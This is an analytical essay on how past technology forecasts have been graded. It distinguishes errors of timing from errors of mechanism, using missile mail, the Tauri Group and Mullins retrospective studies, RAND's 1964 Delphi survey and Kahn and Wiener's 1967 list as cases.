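# What graded technology forecasts show about errors of timing and errors of mechanism

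## Forecasts broken into function, mechanism and date

Technology forecasting means predicting what machines and methods people will have, how well they will work and when they will come into use. It became a structured discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter militarily. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) dates its modern form to *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 report that a committee under the engineer Theodore von Karman wrote for the Army Air Forces. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, then developed the Delphi survey, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again over several rounds. Other forecasters extrapolate trends, assuming that a measured quantity such as cost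 or speed will keep changing at its past rate. Others write scenarios, which are connected stories of how events might unfold, each containing many separate claims.

A forecast's horizon is the time between the day someone makes it and the date it is about. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, calls a forecast long-range if its horizon is ten years or more.

Grading a forecast means comparing it with what happened, using either a stated rule or the verdict of judges. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues had to extract measurable claims from old forecasts before they could score them in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), and they also assessed how much interpretation this took. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel of technologists and futurists rated a hundred innovations that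 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. One of the main results was the share that the panel judged "good and timely", which is a single verdict on two different questions. Muehlhauser looked for a track record of long-range forecasts and found little. Forecasters had often written too vaguely for anyone to judge them, the facts needed to check a precise forecast could be hard to find, and few forecasters had put a number on their confidence.

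Someone who relies on a forecast needs to know how it is likely to be wrong, as well as how often. The National Research Council committee called a forecast successful if people who act on it decide better than they would have without it. By that test, one wrong forecast can be much more useful than another. Joseph Martino, an Air Force officer who wrote on forecasting methods, explained in the radio interview *How Forecasters Forecast* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting) that aircraft makers want only a narrow lead over their competitors, because stretching the state of the art makes an aircraft too expensive. He agreed that a company five years ahead of the industry might lose money. Such a company has the right product too early and may be able to slow down and sell the design later, whereas waiting doesn't help a company that has bet on the wrong kind of engine.

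### The three parts

Let F be the function, or what a technology does for its users, M the mechanism, or the particular device, method or cause that achieves it, and T the date. All three appear in the National Research Council's definition of technology forecasting, which covers the timing of a machine or process "serving some useful purpose". An older breakdown by Martino, reproduced in Fleisher and Bensoussan's *Technological Forecasting* (2007), includes a time horizon, a specific technology and some of its parameters. It starts from a named technology, as most forecasters do.

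Martino's favourite example shows that a forecaster can start from the purpose instead. He plotted the efficiency of the paraffin candle, the kerosene lamp, the acetylene lamp, Edison's carbon filament lamp and their successors against the year each was invented, and the points fell close to a straight line. He thought that someone extending the line in 1940 should have been able to predict something like the gallium arsenide diode, a semiconductor light source, although he doubted that anyone had. The line would have given a usable estimate of how efficient future lamps would be, but would not have shown how they would be built inside.

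With the parts separated, the possible verdicts on a forecast are these:

| What the grader finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| F arrived through M at about T | Correct |
| F arrived through M, clearly earlier or later than T | Timing error |
| F arrived at about T, through something other than M | Mechanism error |
| F arrived through something other than M, and clearly early or late | Both errors |
| F had not arrived when the grader looked | Non-occurrence |
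| An important F arrived that the forecaster never mentioned | Omission |

A verdict of non-occurrence is provisional, since a forecast that looks simply false after thirty years may turn out after fifty to have been wrong only about timing. Omissions do not appear in a list of forecasts, so a grader can find them only by starting from what happened and checking whether the forecasts included it.

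The forecasting method also limits which errors anyone can see. In a typical Delphi survey, the organisers fix the event and ask the panel for a date. The moderator of Martino's interview gave the example of asking when there will be chemicals that let people regrow amputated limbs. The panel's answers might run from 1994 to 2050, with a median of 2025. Because the question already specifies chemicals as the mechanism, panellists who expect limbs to regrow by some other means can't record that by giving a date. The published spread therefore measures their disagreement about the date and leaves out any doubt about the mechanism.

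### Two probabilities in one claim

A forecaster who names a function, a mechanism and a date is making a joint claim, and its probability splits into two factors:

P(F by T through M) = P(F by T) × P(M given F by T)

The first factor is the chance that the function arrives in time by any route. The second is the chance that, if it does, the named mechanism is the route. (For this to work M has to mean the route by which F *first* arrives, so that two mechanisms cannot both count.)

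Suppose a forecaster gives the function a 60% chance of arriving by the date, and gives the named device a 30% chance of being the route if it does. The whole claim then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. There is a 42% chance that the function arrives on time by some other route, and a 40% chance that it does not arrive on time. A second forecaster gives the function only a 20% chance by that date but is 90% sure of the device, so the whole claim again has a probability of 0.18. A grader who marks only the whole claim right or wrong would treat the two forecasts as interchangeable, but a reader should act on them differently. Someone relying on the first has grounds to prepare for the function while keeping the choice of device open, while someone relying on the second has grounds to back the device but not rush.

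The split also shows the effect of a longer horizon. If the first forecaster had twenty more years, the chance of the function might rise to 90%, while the named device's share might fall to 25% because rivals had time to appear. The full claim would then be slightly more likely, at 22.5% instead of 18%. The chance that the function fails to arrive by the date would drop from 40% to 10%, but the chance that it arrives by another route would rise from 42% to 67.5%. With these invented but plausible numbers, the longer horizon removes most of the timing error and increases the mechanism error. Each further claim multiplies the probability by a factor no greater than one, so a long chain of claims can easily fail.

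### Missile mail

On 8 June 1959 the US Navy submarine *Barbero* fired a Regulus I guided missile carrying 3,000 letters in place of its nuclear warhead. The missile landed 22 minutes later at a naval air station in Mayport, Florida, about 100 miles away. In a press release after the flight, Postmaster General Arthur Summerfield forecast that "before man reaches the moon" guided missiles would carry mail "within hours" from New York to California, Britain, India or Australia.

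That wording comes from *Missile Mail*, an article in Mailing Systems Technology by Nancy Pope of the Smithsonian's National Postal Museum. USPS (2024) has "England" where Pope has "Britain". Weird Historian's *Before Email, The Fastest Way To Send Mail Was By Missile* dates the statement to January 1959, five months before the flight. June is the safer date because Pope identifies the press release and cites it in a footnote.

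F is mail between distant cities and continents within hours, M is the guided missile, and T is the first Moon landing, which nobody could have turned into a year until July 1969. The mechanism failed completely. American officials never sent mail by missile again because, according to USPS Federal Credit Union's *Postal History*, missiles could not carry enough mail to be economical. Air & Space Magazine's *When Missiles Delivered the Mail* cites Summerfield's successor, J. Edward Day, who ended the programme, as saying that the letters had taken eight days to arrive. The flight took 22 minutes, but the letters then spent a week in the ordinary post.

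The verdict on this forecast depends on the grading date. A grader in 1970 would have found that it had not come true. Engineers sent the first electronic mail between networked computers in 1971, and the public took up email in the 1990s, so a grader in 2000 would have found that the function had arrived late and by another mechanism. How late depends on whether arrival means first use or wide use.

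The verdict also depends on how broadly the grader describes F. If the function is "sending written words across an ocean within hours", telegraph companies had been selling it since the 1860s, so Summerfield was forecasting something that already existed. If it is "moving a sheet of paper across an ocean within hours at ordinary postage", it still hasn't arrived. Email fulfils the forecast only under a description somewhere between these, such as "a message of any ordinary length, from anyone to anyone, for about the price of a stamp". That seems a fair account of what people wanted from fast mail. But a grader who chooses the description after seeing the outcome can reach nearly any verdict, so the grader has to choose it beforehand.

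Summerfield may have named the missile because he was extrapolating from the impressive device in front of him. The Regulus could strike accurately from 600 miles, Pope writes, and Summerfield's forecast needed something similar with several times the range. Pope also describes the flight as a Cold War signal that American missiles were accurate enough for a civilian post office to use, so Summerfield had good reason to promote missiles whatever he privately expected. A single case cannot show which explanation is right, and this one is useful mainly for showing how the labels apply.

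### What anchoring originally meant

This habit of thought is called "anchoring", a term borrowed from psychology. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman used it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* for a fairly narrow effect, in which people who estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value usually adjust too little, so their estimates are biased towards that value. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel gave 10 and 45 when it gave 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the difference.

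The starting point can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. High-school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight, which is 40,320. Their median estimate was 2,250 when the product was written in descending order, beginning 8 × 7 × 6, and 512 when it was written in ascending order.

Dates are numbers, so anchoring in this original sense applies directly to T. Tversky and Kahneman attributed to anchoring people's common tendency to overestimate the chance that every step of a plan will succeed, which makes them too optimistic about finishing on time. They also thought it partly explained why the ranges people give are too narrow. When subjects gave limits that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, the value fell outside them about 30% of the time. A forecaster with this bias would tend to give dates that are too early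 for projects with many steps, and to be too sure of dates in general.

The abstract of *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) says that people usually anchor in numerical prediction, when a relevant value is available. Applying the idea to M extends it beyond numerical prediction, because guided missiles and email are not values and no scale measures the distance between them. Forecasters may well anchor on current mechanisms, starting from the devices and methods of their own day and adjusting too little. Supporting that claim requires evidence about devices, which the wheel-of-fortune result does not provide.

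### Rival explanations of forecast error

One explanation for errors in long-range forecasts is that forecasters mainly get the timing wrong. They see roughly what is coming and how it will work, but misjudge how long the engineering, investment and public acceptance will take. The other explanation is that they mainly get the mechanism wrong. They see that people will want a certain function, but assume that technology they already know will provide it.

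A third possibility, which conflicts with the second, is that forecasters attend to mechanism too little. Someone who extends a curve, or only names an outcome and a year, may never have asked what would have to cause that outcome, and so may have no warning when the causes change. People who teach forecasting methods worry about this. The National Research Council committee cautioned that extrapolation becomes less reliable if the forces behind a trend shift substantially. Technology Futures, a forecasting consultancy, makes the same complaint about extrapolators. Martino, though he liked the lamp curve, conceded in his radio interview that the forces behind a trend tend to change over longer periods, and the trend with them.

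A reader who accepts the timing explanation should widen the forecast's dates and keep the rest. One who accepts the anchoring explanation should trust the predicted function but be less certain about the device. If the third explanation is right, forecasters should put more work into mechanism, even if the one they name turns out to be wrong.

Evidence could in principle show whether forecasts fail mainly on timing or on mechanism. If timing is the main problem, many forecasts that failed by their date should come true later, through the mechanism the forecaster named. Testing this requires grading the same forecasts twice, decades apart.

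Evidence of anchoring on current mechanisms would be forecasters naming existing devices more often than those devices turn out to provide the function. Failed forecasts that named an existing device are not enough to show this, because existing devices often succeed and naming one can be the best bet available. If 90 of 100 forecasts rely on a device already in use, and the function arrives through such a device in 60 of those 100 cases, the forecasters have adjusted too little. If the two figures match, they have merely been unlucky in particular cases. Experiments on fixation, in which people who have seen one design tend to reproduce its features, could show the bias at work, though over minutes rather than decades.

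If forecasts failed because forecasters neglected mechanism, those who spelled out the causes they were relying on should have done better than those who gave only a trend or a date, comparing forecasts of the same kind and horizon. Failures among the forecasters who gave only a trend or a date should also cluster where the driving forces changed.

All of these tests need a grader to write down the forecast's function, mechanism and date separately before looking at the outcome, then mark each one. Nobody appears to have done that for a large sample. Most graders asked whether the predicted development happened and whether it happened on time, so their scores measure the accuracy of the date most directly.

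## Large samples of dated forecasts scored by rule

The largest sets of graded technology forecasts come from two studies by The Tauri Group, a US consultancy whose space and technology arm later became Bryce Space and Technology. The Pentagon's research and engineering office commissioned them as a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that the analysts verified 310 forecasts in the first study. In the second, which they finished in 2012, they extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, kept the 2,092 that were specific enough to assess, and established the outcomes of 1,055.

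The paper by Fye and colleagues grew out of the first study. The analysts had recorded nine attributes of each forecast: its method, its horizon, the area of technology, the type of prediction, the technology's maturity and complexity, where the forecast came from, the region it was about, and the kind of publication it appeared in. Only method and horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy.

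Carie Mullins, one of the paper's authors, then ran a third study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), which covered forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. Muehlhauser commissioned it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and chose 17 documents whose authors seemed to have put real effort into forecasting and to know that it was hard. One of them turned out to cite other people's forecasts, which left 16. They include UN population projections, two NASA reports on space technology, *The Limits to Growth* (1972), the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and a 1964 Delphi survey by RAND.

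Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from these documents, found 761 specific enough to assess, and verified 435. They dropped 12 with extreme date errors before running the statistical tests, leaving 423. Only 128 of the 435 verified forecasts are about technology. Another 135 are about population, 91 are about the economy, and the rest cover energy, the environment and natural resources.

### The scoring rule

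The analysts first turned each forecast into a claim they could check. Their standard lexicon defined "soon" as one to five years, "several" as four to ten and "substantial" as more than 30%. They treated forecasts that an event "will", "should" or "probably" happen as firm predictions and excluded forecasts that it "may" or "could" happen. They then looked for the year in which the event had occurred, using at least two independent sources where they could, and rated how much interpretation they had needed. In the third study, 41% of the verified forecasts needed a moderate amount or a lot of interpretation.

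The next step was to decide whether the event had come close enough to its date. Let S be the year the forecaster made the forecast, T the year forecast and O the year the event occurred. The forecast succeeds if

|O − T| ≤ 0.3 × (T − S)

so the event may come early or late by up to 30% of the horizon. (If the forecaster gave a range of years, the event had to fall inside that range.) An event that came outside the window made the forecast a failure, and so did an event that had not come at all.

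The window therefore widens with the horizon. Here is how it works out for two forecasts about the year 2000:

| | 10-year forecast | 30-year forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the forecast | 1990 | 1970 |
| Allowed error | 3 years | 9 years |
| Window | 1997–2003 | 1991–2009 |
| Calendar years in the window | 7 | 19 |
| Chance that a random guess succeeds | 12% | 32% |

If the event comes in 2005, the forecast made in 1990 fails and the one made in 1970 succeeds, although both named the same year. A proportional window is reasonable, since people planning thirty years ahead don't need to know the year to within three years. But it means that success rates at different horizons come from tests of different difficulty.

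The analysts also measured the date error. The signed error, O − T, is positive when the event came later than forecast (the forecaster was too optimistic) and negative when it came earlier. The absolute error is the same number without the sign. The average signed error shows whether forecasters tend to pick dates that are too early or too late, and the average absolute error shows how far off they typically are.

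The last row of the table comes from Mullins's benchmark, the success rate of someone guessing at random. Mullins assumed that the event was equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year span, which is the longest horizon in the sample (36 years) plus the largest date error that the team kept (23 years). For a horizon of h years the chance of landing in the window is then

(1 + 0.6h) / 59

where the 1 stands for the forecast year itself. Averaging this over every horizon from 1 to 36 years gives the 21% against which Mullins tested each method.

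### Success rates

Fye and colleagues counted 38–39% of forecasts as successes at horizons of up to ten years. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that the figure was 14% at eleven years or more, and that the study removed horizons above twenty years as outliers. Mullins concluded that no time frame was more accurate than another. In the third study, 34% of ten-year forecasts succeeded, as did 33% of those with horizons of 11 to 20 years and 36% of those beyond 20 years.

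That conclusion does not account for the wider window in which longer-range forecasts count as correct. Averaging Mullins's own chance formula over each band of horizons gives a random guesser about 12% at ten years, 17% at 11 to 20 years and 31% at 21 to 36 years. So the ten-year forecasters did almost three times as well as chance, while those looking more than twenty years ahead did only slightly better than chance. These figures overstate a guesser's chances, because they assume that the event happened within the 59 years, and many of the forecast events never did. Correcting for this would lower all three figures, but forecasters would still lose most of their advantage as the horizon grew, unless long-range events were much less likely to happen at all.

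The gap between the two studies is harder to explain. Mullins's technology forecasts, all with horizons of at least ten years, succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 14% for Fye and colleagues' forecasts beyond ten years, although both studies used the same scoring rule. The choice of documents probably explains much of the gap. Among the documents in Mullins's sample with at least 28 verified forecasts, success ranged from 16% for RAND's Delphi survey to 68% for NASA's *Outlook for Space*. Choosing a few different reports could therefore change the overall rate substantially, and Muehlhauser had chosen these for their seriousness.

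The same problem affects comparisons between methods. Forecasters who extended a measured series (quantitative trend analysis) succeeded 48% of the time, and those who polled experts (expert sourcing) 16%. Mullins's counts can also be used to work out how many of the forecast events had happened at all by the time the analysts last checked, which for many forecasts was between 2015 and 2018. The table adds back the twelve outliers because those events did happen, though at very different dates from those forecast.

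| Method | Verified forecasts | Event had happened | Happened within the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 54 (68%) | 38 (48%) |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 26 (70%) | 15 (41%) |
| Models | 109 | 64 (59%) | 41 (38%) |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 69 (52%) | 40 (30%) |
| Expert sourcing | 61 | 22 (36%) | 10 (16%) |
| All, including two methods with under ten forecasts each | 435 | 248 (57%) | 152 (35%) |

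Fye and colleagues found that expert sourcing produced the most forecasts whose events came true, while quantitative methods gave the most accurate results. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. In the later sample the experts did worst on both counts. But nearly all of their forecasts come from the RAND survey, whose panel had to predict when developments such as general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases would happen. Most of the quantitative forecasts are UN projections of urban and rural population or NASA's extensions of measured performance. The difference between the two groups' results therefore reflects the questions as much as the methods, and neither study shows what experts are good at. Tests of trend methods on long records of costs offer a cleaner comparison.

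Mullins also reported that every method does better than an uninformed guess, but the tests do not support this. Each one tested whether the data were strong enough to reject the assumption that the method was at least as good as guessing. Expert sourcing scored 17% after the team removed outliers, which was below the 21% benchmark, but not significantly. In an appendix table that keeps the outliers, it scores 15% and the same test gives a probability of 0.04, which by the usual standard would count as worse than guessing. The benchmark is also too low for this sample because it averages in horizons of one to nine years, which the study excluded. Without them, it rises to about 25%.

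Population forecasts succeeded most often (41%) and economic forecasts least often (18%). Success rates varied more widely in an older sample. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions from those fifty years with what had happened since. According to O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, a textbook extract, Wise sorted the predictions into 18 areas, and the share that proved right ranged from 18% of 22 housing forecasts to 78% of 18 forecasts about new materials. The median across areas was 45%, and the middle half of the areas fell between 38% and 51%.

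Most of that spread could be luck. If every area had about twenty forecasts and the same underlying rate of 45%, chance alone would put the middle half of the areas within seven or eight points of 45%, which is about what Wise found. The results for housing and new materials are harder to attribute to chance, but with samples this small, the ranking of the areas in between carries little information.

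Wise found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. Predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, as one would expect if a forecast about effects has to get both the technology and its effects right.

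Other graders have scored long-range forecasts much higher. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* reports a score of about 80% for computing and communication, and the military forecasts that Kott and Perconti examined received high overall scores. Expert panels assigned these scores by judgment, without using a window of years around the forecast date.

### Late, or not at all

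Mullins's counts allow a rough division of the failures. Of the 435 verified forecasts, 152 succeeded and 283 failed. In 96 of the failures the event did happen, but outside the window. In the other 187 it had not happened when the analysts last checked. So about a third of the failures were timing errors under the rule, and two-thirds were non-occurrences. (These figures come from subtracting one of Mullins's tables from another, and the tables don't agree perfectly. Successes add up to 152 by method and 147 by subject.)

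If forecasters mainly got dates wrong, more of the failed forecasts should have come true eventually. Many of these forecasts were about the year 2000, so the predicted events had at least fifteen more years to happen. The predictions in Wise's sample had even longer, but by 1976, at least 36 years after the latest of them, fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Some forecasts evidently come true late, but a large share stay wrong for decades.

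However, forecasts can fail to come true because of quite different mistakes. NASA's 1976 report forecast that a given set of mission objectives would need at least 30% less data in 2000 than in 1974. The analysts compared the Skylab missions of the 1970s, which they put at about 5 gigabytes in total, with the Terra satellite, launched in 1999, which sent down 194 gigabytes a day. The forecast had the direction wrong and is unlikely to come true later. The same report forecast that closed life-support systems, which recycle everything a crew needs, would support large crews in space or on the Moon by 2000. Nobody had built one by June 2018, but somebody still may. The analysts recorded both forecasts as unrealised.

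The sample also includes some failures twice. Two NASA forecasts, from different pages of the same report, each predicted that Earth-observation satellites in 2000 would return at least 10^13 bits of images a day (about 1,164 gigabytes), and both failed for the same reason. Forecasts that succeed or fail together provide less information than the same number of independent forecasts, but Mullins's significance tests treat each one as independent.

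### Are dates too early as often as too late?

Fye and colleagues observed that forecasters overestimate how long an event will take as often as they underestimate it, and Mullins reached the same conclusion. The later data seem to support this well. Weighting each method's average by its number of forecasts gives a mean signed error of about −1 year, so events came about a year earlier than forecast on average. The mean absolute error is about six years.

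But a forecast can have a date error only if its event has happened. Mullins states this in an appendix, and calculated the errors from 236 forecasts, leaving out the 187 unrealised ones. The most over-optimistic forecasts would be among those 187. The life-support forecast was already 18 years late in 2018 but adds nothing to the average. If engineers had built the system in 2010, it would have added an error of ten years.

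Leaving out unrealised events removes only optimistic errors, in which the event comes later than forecast. When an event came early, its date error is included in the average unless it exceeds 23 years, the team's cut-off for outliers. The same cut-off applies to late events, but they must also happen before the analysts stop checking. If the analysts last checked a forecast for 2000 in 2018, the largest optimistic error they could record was 18 years.

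By a rough calculation, the mean signed error would move from about −1 year to about +3.5 years if half of the 187 missing forecasts are of events that will eventually happen, each 15 years late. Fifteen years is the smallest possible error for a forecast about 2000 if the event had still not happened by 2015. The true figure depends on how many of those events ever happen, which nobody knows. The finding of balance therefore holds only for events that have already occurred. The analysts developed their tests during the earlier studies, so the same gap probably underlies the finding by Fye and colleagues.

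The 23-year cut-off mostly removed events that came early. In nine of the twelve outliers, the event came far earlier than forecast, and in five of those it came before the forecast was made. One of these five is a 1964 forecast for 1984 whose event was dated to 1942. It is apparently the RAND panel's forecast of a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon, which the analysts matched with the bazooka, though the panel can hardly have meant that. Mullins noted that the RAND report yielded a number of such forecasts, which the researchers suspected they had misread.

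This also casts doubt on the experts' record on dates. Expert forecasts that came true did so an average of 6.3 years early, which would make experts the most pessimistic group. Some of that pessimism may be real, but some probably comes from analysts matching vague descriptions of future devices to older ones.

### Muehlhauser's objections

Muehlhauser, who paid for the third study, advised against drawing major substantive conclusions from it. Vague wording is common in old forecasts and makes their dates especially hard to grade. RAND's panel expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser pointed out that the internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the forecast came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. The size of the date error would then depend on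 which meaning the grader chose.

When forecasters did state their confidence, the scoring rules discarded most of that information. Mullins's team treated any forecast with a chance of 60% or more as a prediction that the event would happen, and any with 40% or less as a prediction that it would not, so forecasts of 60% and 95% would get the same mark. A success rate of 48% is poor for forecasters who were nearly certain but about right for those who thought the odds were even.

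Judging whether a forecaster did well also requires knowing how hard the question was, and the sample has no baseline for that. Muehlhauser did not find the random-guess benchmark convincing and would have liked to compare the forecasts with a poll of educated people at the time or with a straight-line projection, but nobody had collected either. The sample includes easy questions. For example, NASA's forecasters expected that between 1975 and 2000 the US space programme would return more data to Earth than it had in 1974, and the analysts marked this as a success with a date error of half a year.

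The objection most specific to the study is that its scoring treats every forecast as a claim about when something will *first* happen, although many forecasts describe the state of the world in a given year. In 1975 a forecaster predicted that in 1985 the deep-space communication stations at Goldstone in California, Madrid and Canberra would each have two 64-metre antennas and one 26-metre antenna. The analysts found that the stations already had this arrangement in 1972. They marked the forecast wrong, with a date error of 13 years, because the arrangement did not begin around 1985. If the stations still had it in 1985, the forecast was right, but the database records it as 13 years too pessimistic.

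A 1978 forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990 also failed under the rule, because the rate had reached 55% in 1985 and the window did not open until 1986. The actual figure in 1990 was 58.5%, and Muehlhauser thought the forecast nearly correct.

Other forecasts have no date of arrival. One was that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, and another was that world population in 2000 would be below seven billion. Mullins writes in the appendix that the dataset contains no negative forecasts, which seems inconsistent with the fusion forecast. Muehlhauser found that many forecasts of these kinds had received a date error of exactly zero. These zeros make the dates look more accurate on average than they were, and move the average signed error towards the balance between early and late forecasts that Mullins reported.

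Muehlhauser gave examples of these problems but did not count how many records each one affects, so it is unclear how much they distort the results. They affect the date errors most. The overall success rate is somewhat more reliable, and the finding that many events had not happened after an extra fifteen years or so is more reliable still, because it doesn't depend on choosing an exact year.

### Where mechanism would appear

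These samples contain very little about whether forecasters predicted the right device. The population forecasts, the largest group, do not name a device. For the technology forecasts, Mullins's spreadsheet has columns for the forecasting method, the region, the predicted year, the year of occurrence and the degree to which the event came about, but none for whether people got the same function in another way.

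The selection rules also excluded causal forecasts, of the form "because of X, Y will happen", which Mullins's team considered unverifiable. Only eight of the 769 forecasts failed the assessment, for being either causal or too vague, but the exclusion means that the sample cannot be used to test whether forecasters who explained their reasons did better than those who gave only a date.

The 187 non-occurrences probably still include some mechanism errors. NASA's forecasters expected spacecraft antennas working at 15 gigahertz to reach 180 metres across by 2000. The largest the analysts found for that year was 9.1 metres, and they marked the forecast as not realised at all. They noted that this frequency band is attractive because it works with smaller antennas than older bands do. If NASA wanted giant antennas to move more data, engineers may have met part of that need in a way that made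 giant antennas unnecessary. But the forecast doesn't state the antennas' purpose, so a grader would have to guess it before calling this a mechanism error.

Conversely, a forecast device can arrive before it is shown to serve its purpose. NASA also forecast that between 1975 and 2000 it would become possible to develop reusable heavy-lift rockets that land vertically, for cheap transport to orbit. By 2018 such a rocket existed, but the analysts judged that it had not yet demonstrated the low cost. The spreadsheet lists this forecast as a failure with the note "somewhat realized", and it counts in the success rate the same way as the antenna forecast.

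Muehlhauser suggested that the collection might be worth judging again by other methods. Marking function and mechanism separately would be manageable, since the technology forecasts include only 81 failures.

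## Expert studies of the future judged decades later

Several groups have asked experts which parts of well-known studies of the future came true. Unlike an analyst who applies a fixed scoring window, expert judges can give credit to a forecaster who foresaw the right thing in slightly the wrong form. Most of the resulting scores are much higher than those in the large samples, largely because the groups counted success differently.

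### RAND's Delphi survey, 1964

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, described the first Delphi survey to be published. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of the 82 respondents, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 people returned each one.

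The two researchers told the science panel that a study extrapolating from current technology almost unavoidably leaves out discontinuous advances. They therefore asked the panelists to start from the world's needs and list inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. The answers were condensed into 49 items.

In the second round, each member divided the probability of each item among a series of time intervals. The researchers used these probabilities to find the year by which that member gave the item an even chance, then reported the median of these years and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers. In the third round they announced ten items on which the panel roughly agreed and chose 17 of the others to pursue, rewording some of them. They asked members whose dates fell outside the main range to give reasons. In the last round they circulated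 the minority's reasons alongside the majority's opinion and asked for dates again.

The panel's answers usually converged, and the median item's quartile range shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. But the dates could move a long way. The panel's median date for the wide use of drugs that change personality was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question and the panel's membership had changed, and they could not tell how much each had contributed to the shift. Much the same group gave all three dates within a few months, so a grader who scores the final date is scoring only one of the group's answers.

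The panels also gave the year by which they were 90% confident each event would happen. It was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-chance year, so an event with an even chance of happening within 20 years would reach a 90% chance only after 36. If a panel's probabilities were exactly right and followed a bell curve with that spread, an event would have about a 37% chance of landing within 30% of the median horizon. With a longer tail of late dates, the chance would be about 50%. The 16% that Mullins's team gave the survey is still poor, but it should be compared with roughly 40%, not 100%.

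Helmer (1977), in *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, gave a more favorable account of the method. He reported that researchers at the Institute for the Future had checked older Delphi forecasts and found that about 60% of the events given a 60% probability had occurred. The article he cites dates from 1970, so the check could cover only the first few years of forecasts that ran for decades.

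The space panel's dates were very good while it was describing an existing timetable. It put the first crewed Moon landing between 1968 and 1970. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the quartile ranges for the next 15 years were remarkably narrow, and thought the panel was relying on the space programme's firm schedule. The forecasts beyond that schedule failed. The summary for 1984 included a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus. Rockets remained the right mechanism, but the government stopped funding the programme at the rate the panel had assumed.

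The weapons panel showed how much a forecast date can depend on funding. Its members forecast two dates for each system, one under current policy and one under a crash programme. For more than half the systems, the crash programme cut the forecast wait by at least half. When they then had to give a single date, which meant guessing whether anyone would order a crash programme, their answers became about 30% less precise.

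*The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016) lists 13 forecasts from the survey that were on target and five big misses. The hits include desalination, oral contraceptives, organ transplants, artificial organs, centralised data banks and automated translation. The misses are fusion power, general immunisation against disease, limited weather control, a landing on Mars, and a world population below six billion in 2000.

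Gordon called this a cursory review, and it favours the survey. All 13 hits come from the first 19 items on the science panel's list, which was in date order. Gordon left the Moon base out of the misses. Oral contraceptives were already on sale in the United States in 1960. The panel expected automated translation between 1971 and 1975, decades before it was good enough for general use, so it counts as a hit only if the date is ignored.

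The population forecast was far off in the other direction. The panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000 and about 8 billion in 2100. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, points out that there were already 7.8 billion in 2020, so the forecast was about 80 years out. The science panel had been right that cheap contraception would be available, but the population panel had to judge how many people would accept it, which its members found the hardest factor to predict.

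For *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977), researchers asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their own predictions. The forecasts were also too optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred innovations appeared in their book *The Year 2000* (1967). Kahn was a nuclear strategist who had left RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank. Richard Albright, who wrote *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities grade the list independently. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, sets out their scale:

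1. "Bingo", a truly remarkable prediction that has materialised
2. "Okay", a good prediction that has materialised
3. "Not yet"
4. "Oops", just wrong
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower. This can be stricter than a majority vote. If five judges give a forecast a 2 and three give it a 3, the average is 2.375 and the forecast fails, although most judges think it came true. The scale also has no grade for a forecast whose underlying need was met in some other way. A judge who saw email as a version of missile mail would have had to choose between "okay" and "oops".

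About 45% of the forecasts passed. Albright sorted them into nine fields, including materials, defence, aerospace and health. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, and no other field did better than about 50%. Andy Hines, who runs a graduate programme in foresight at the University of Houston, regraded the list alone and found that 49% had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% were close. Hines had read Albright's results first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent gradings.

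Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates, but also that the book did not attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, so their confidence is hard to determine. Muehlhauser looked at their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The upper end of that range is odds of 5 to 1, or 83%, so items on the main list should have probabilities above 83%. On this reading, Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident.

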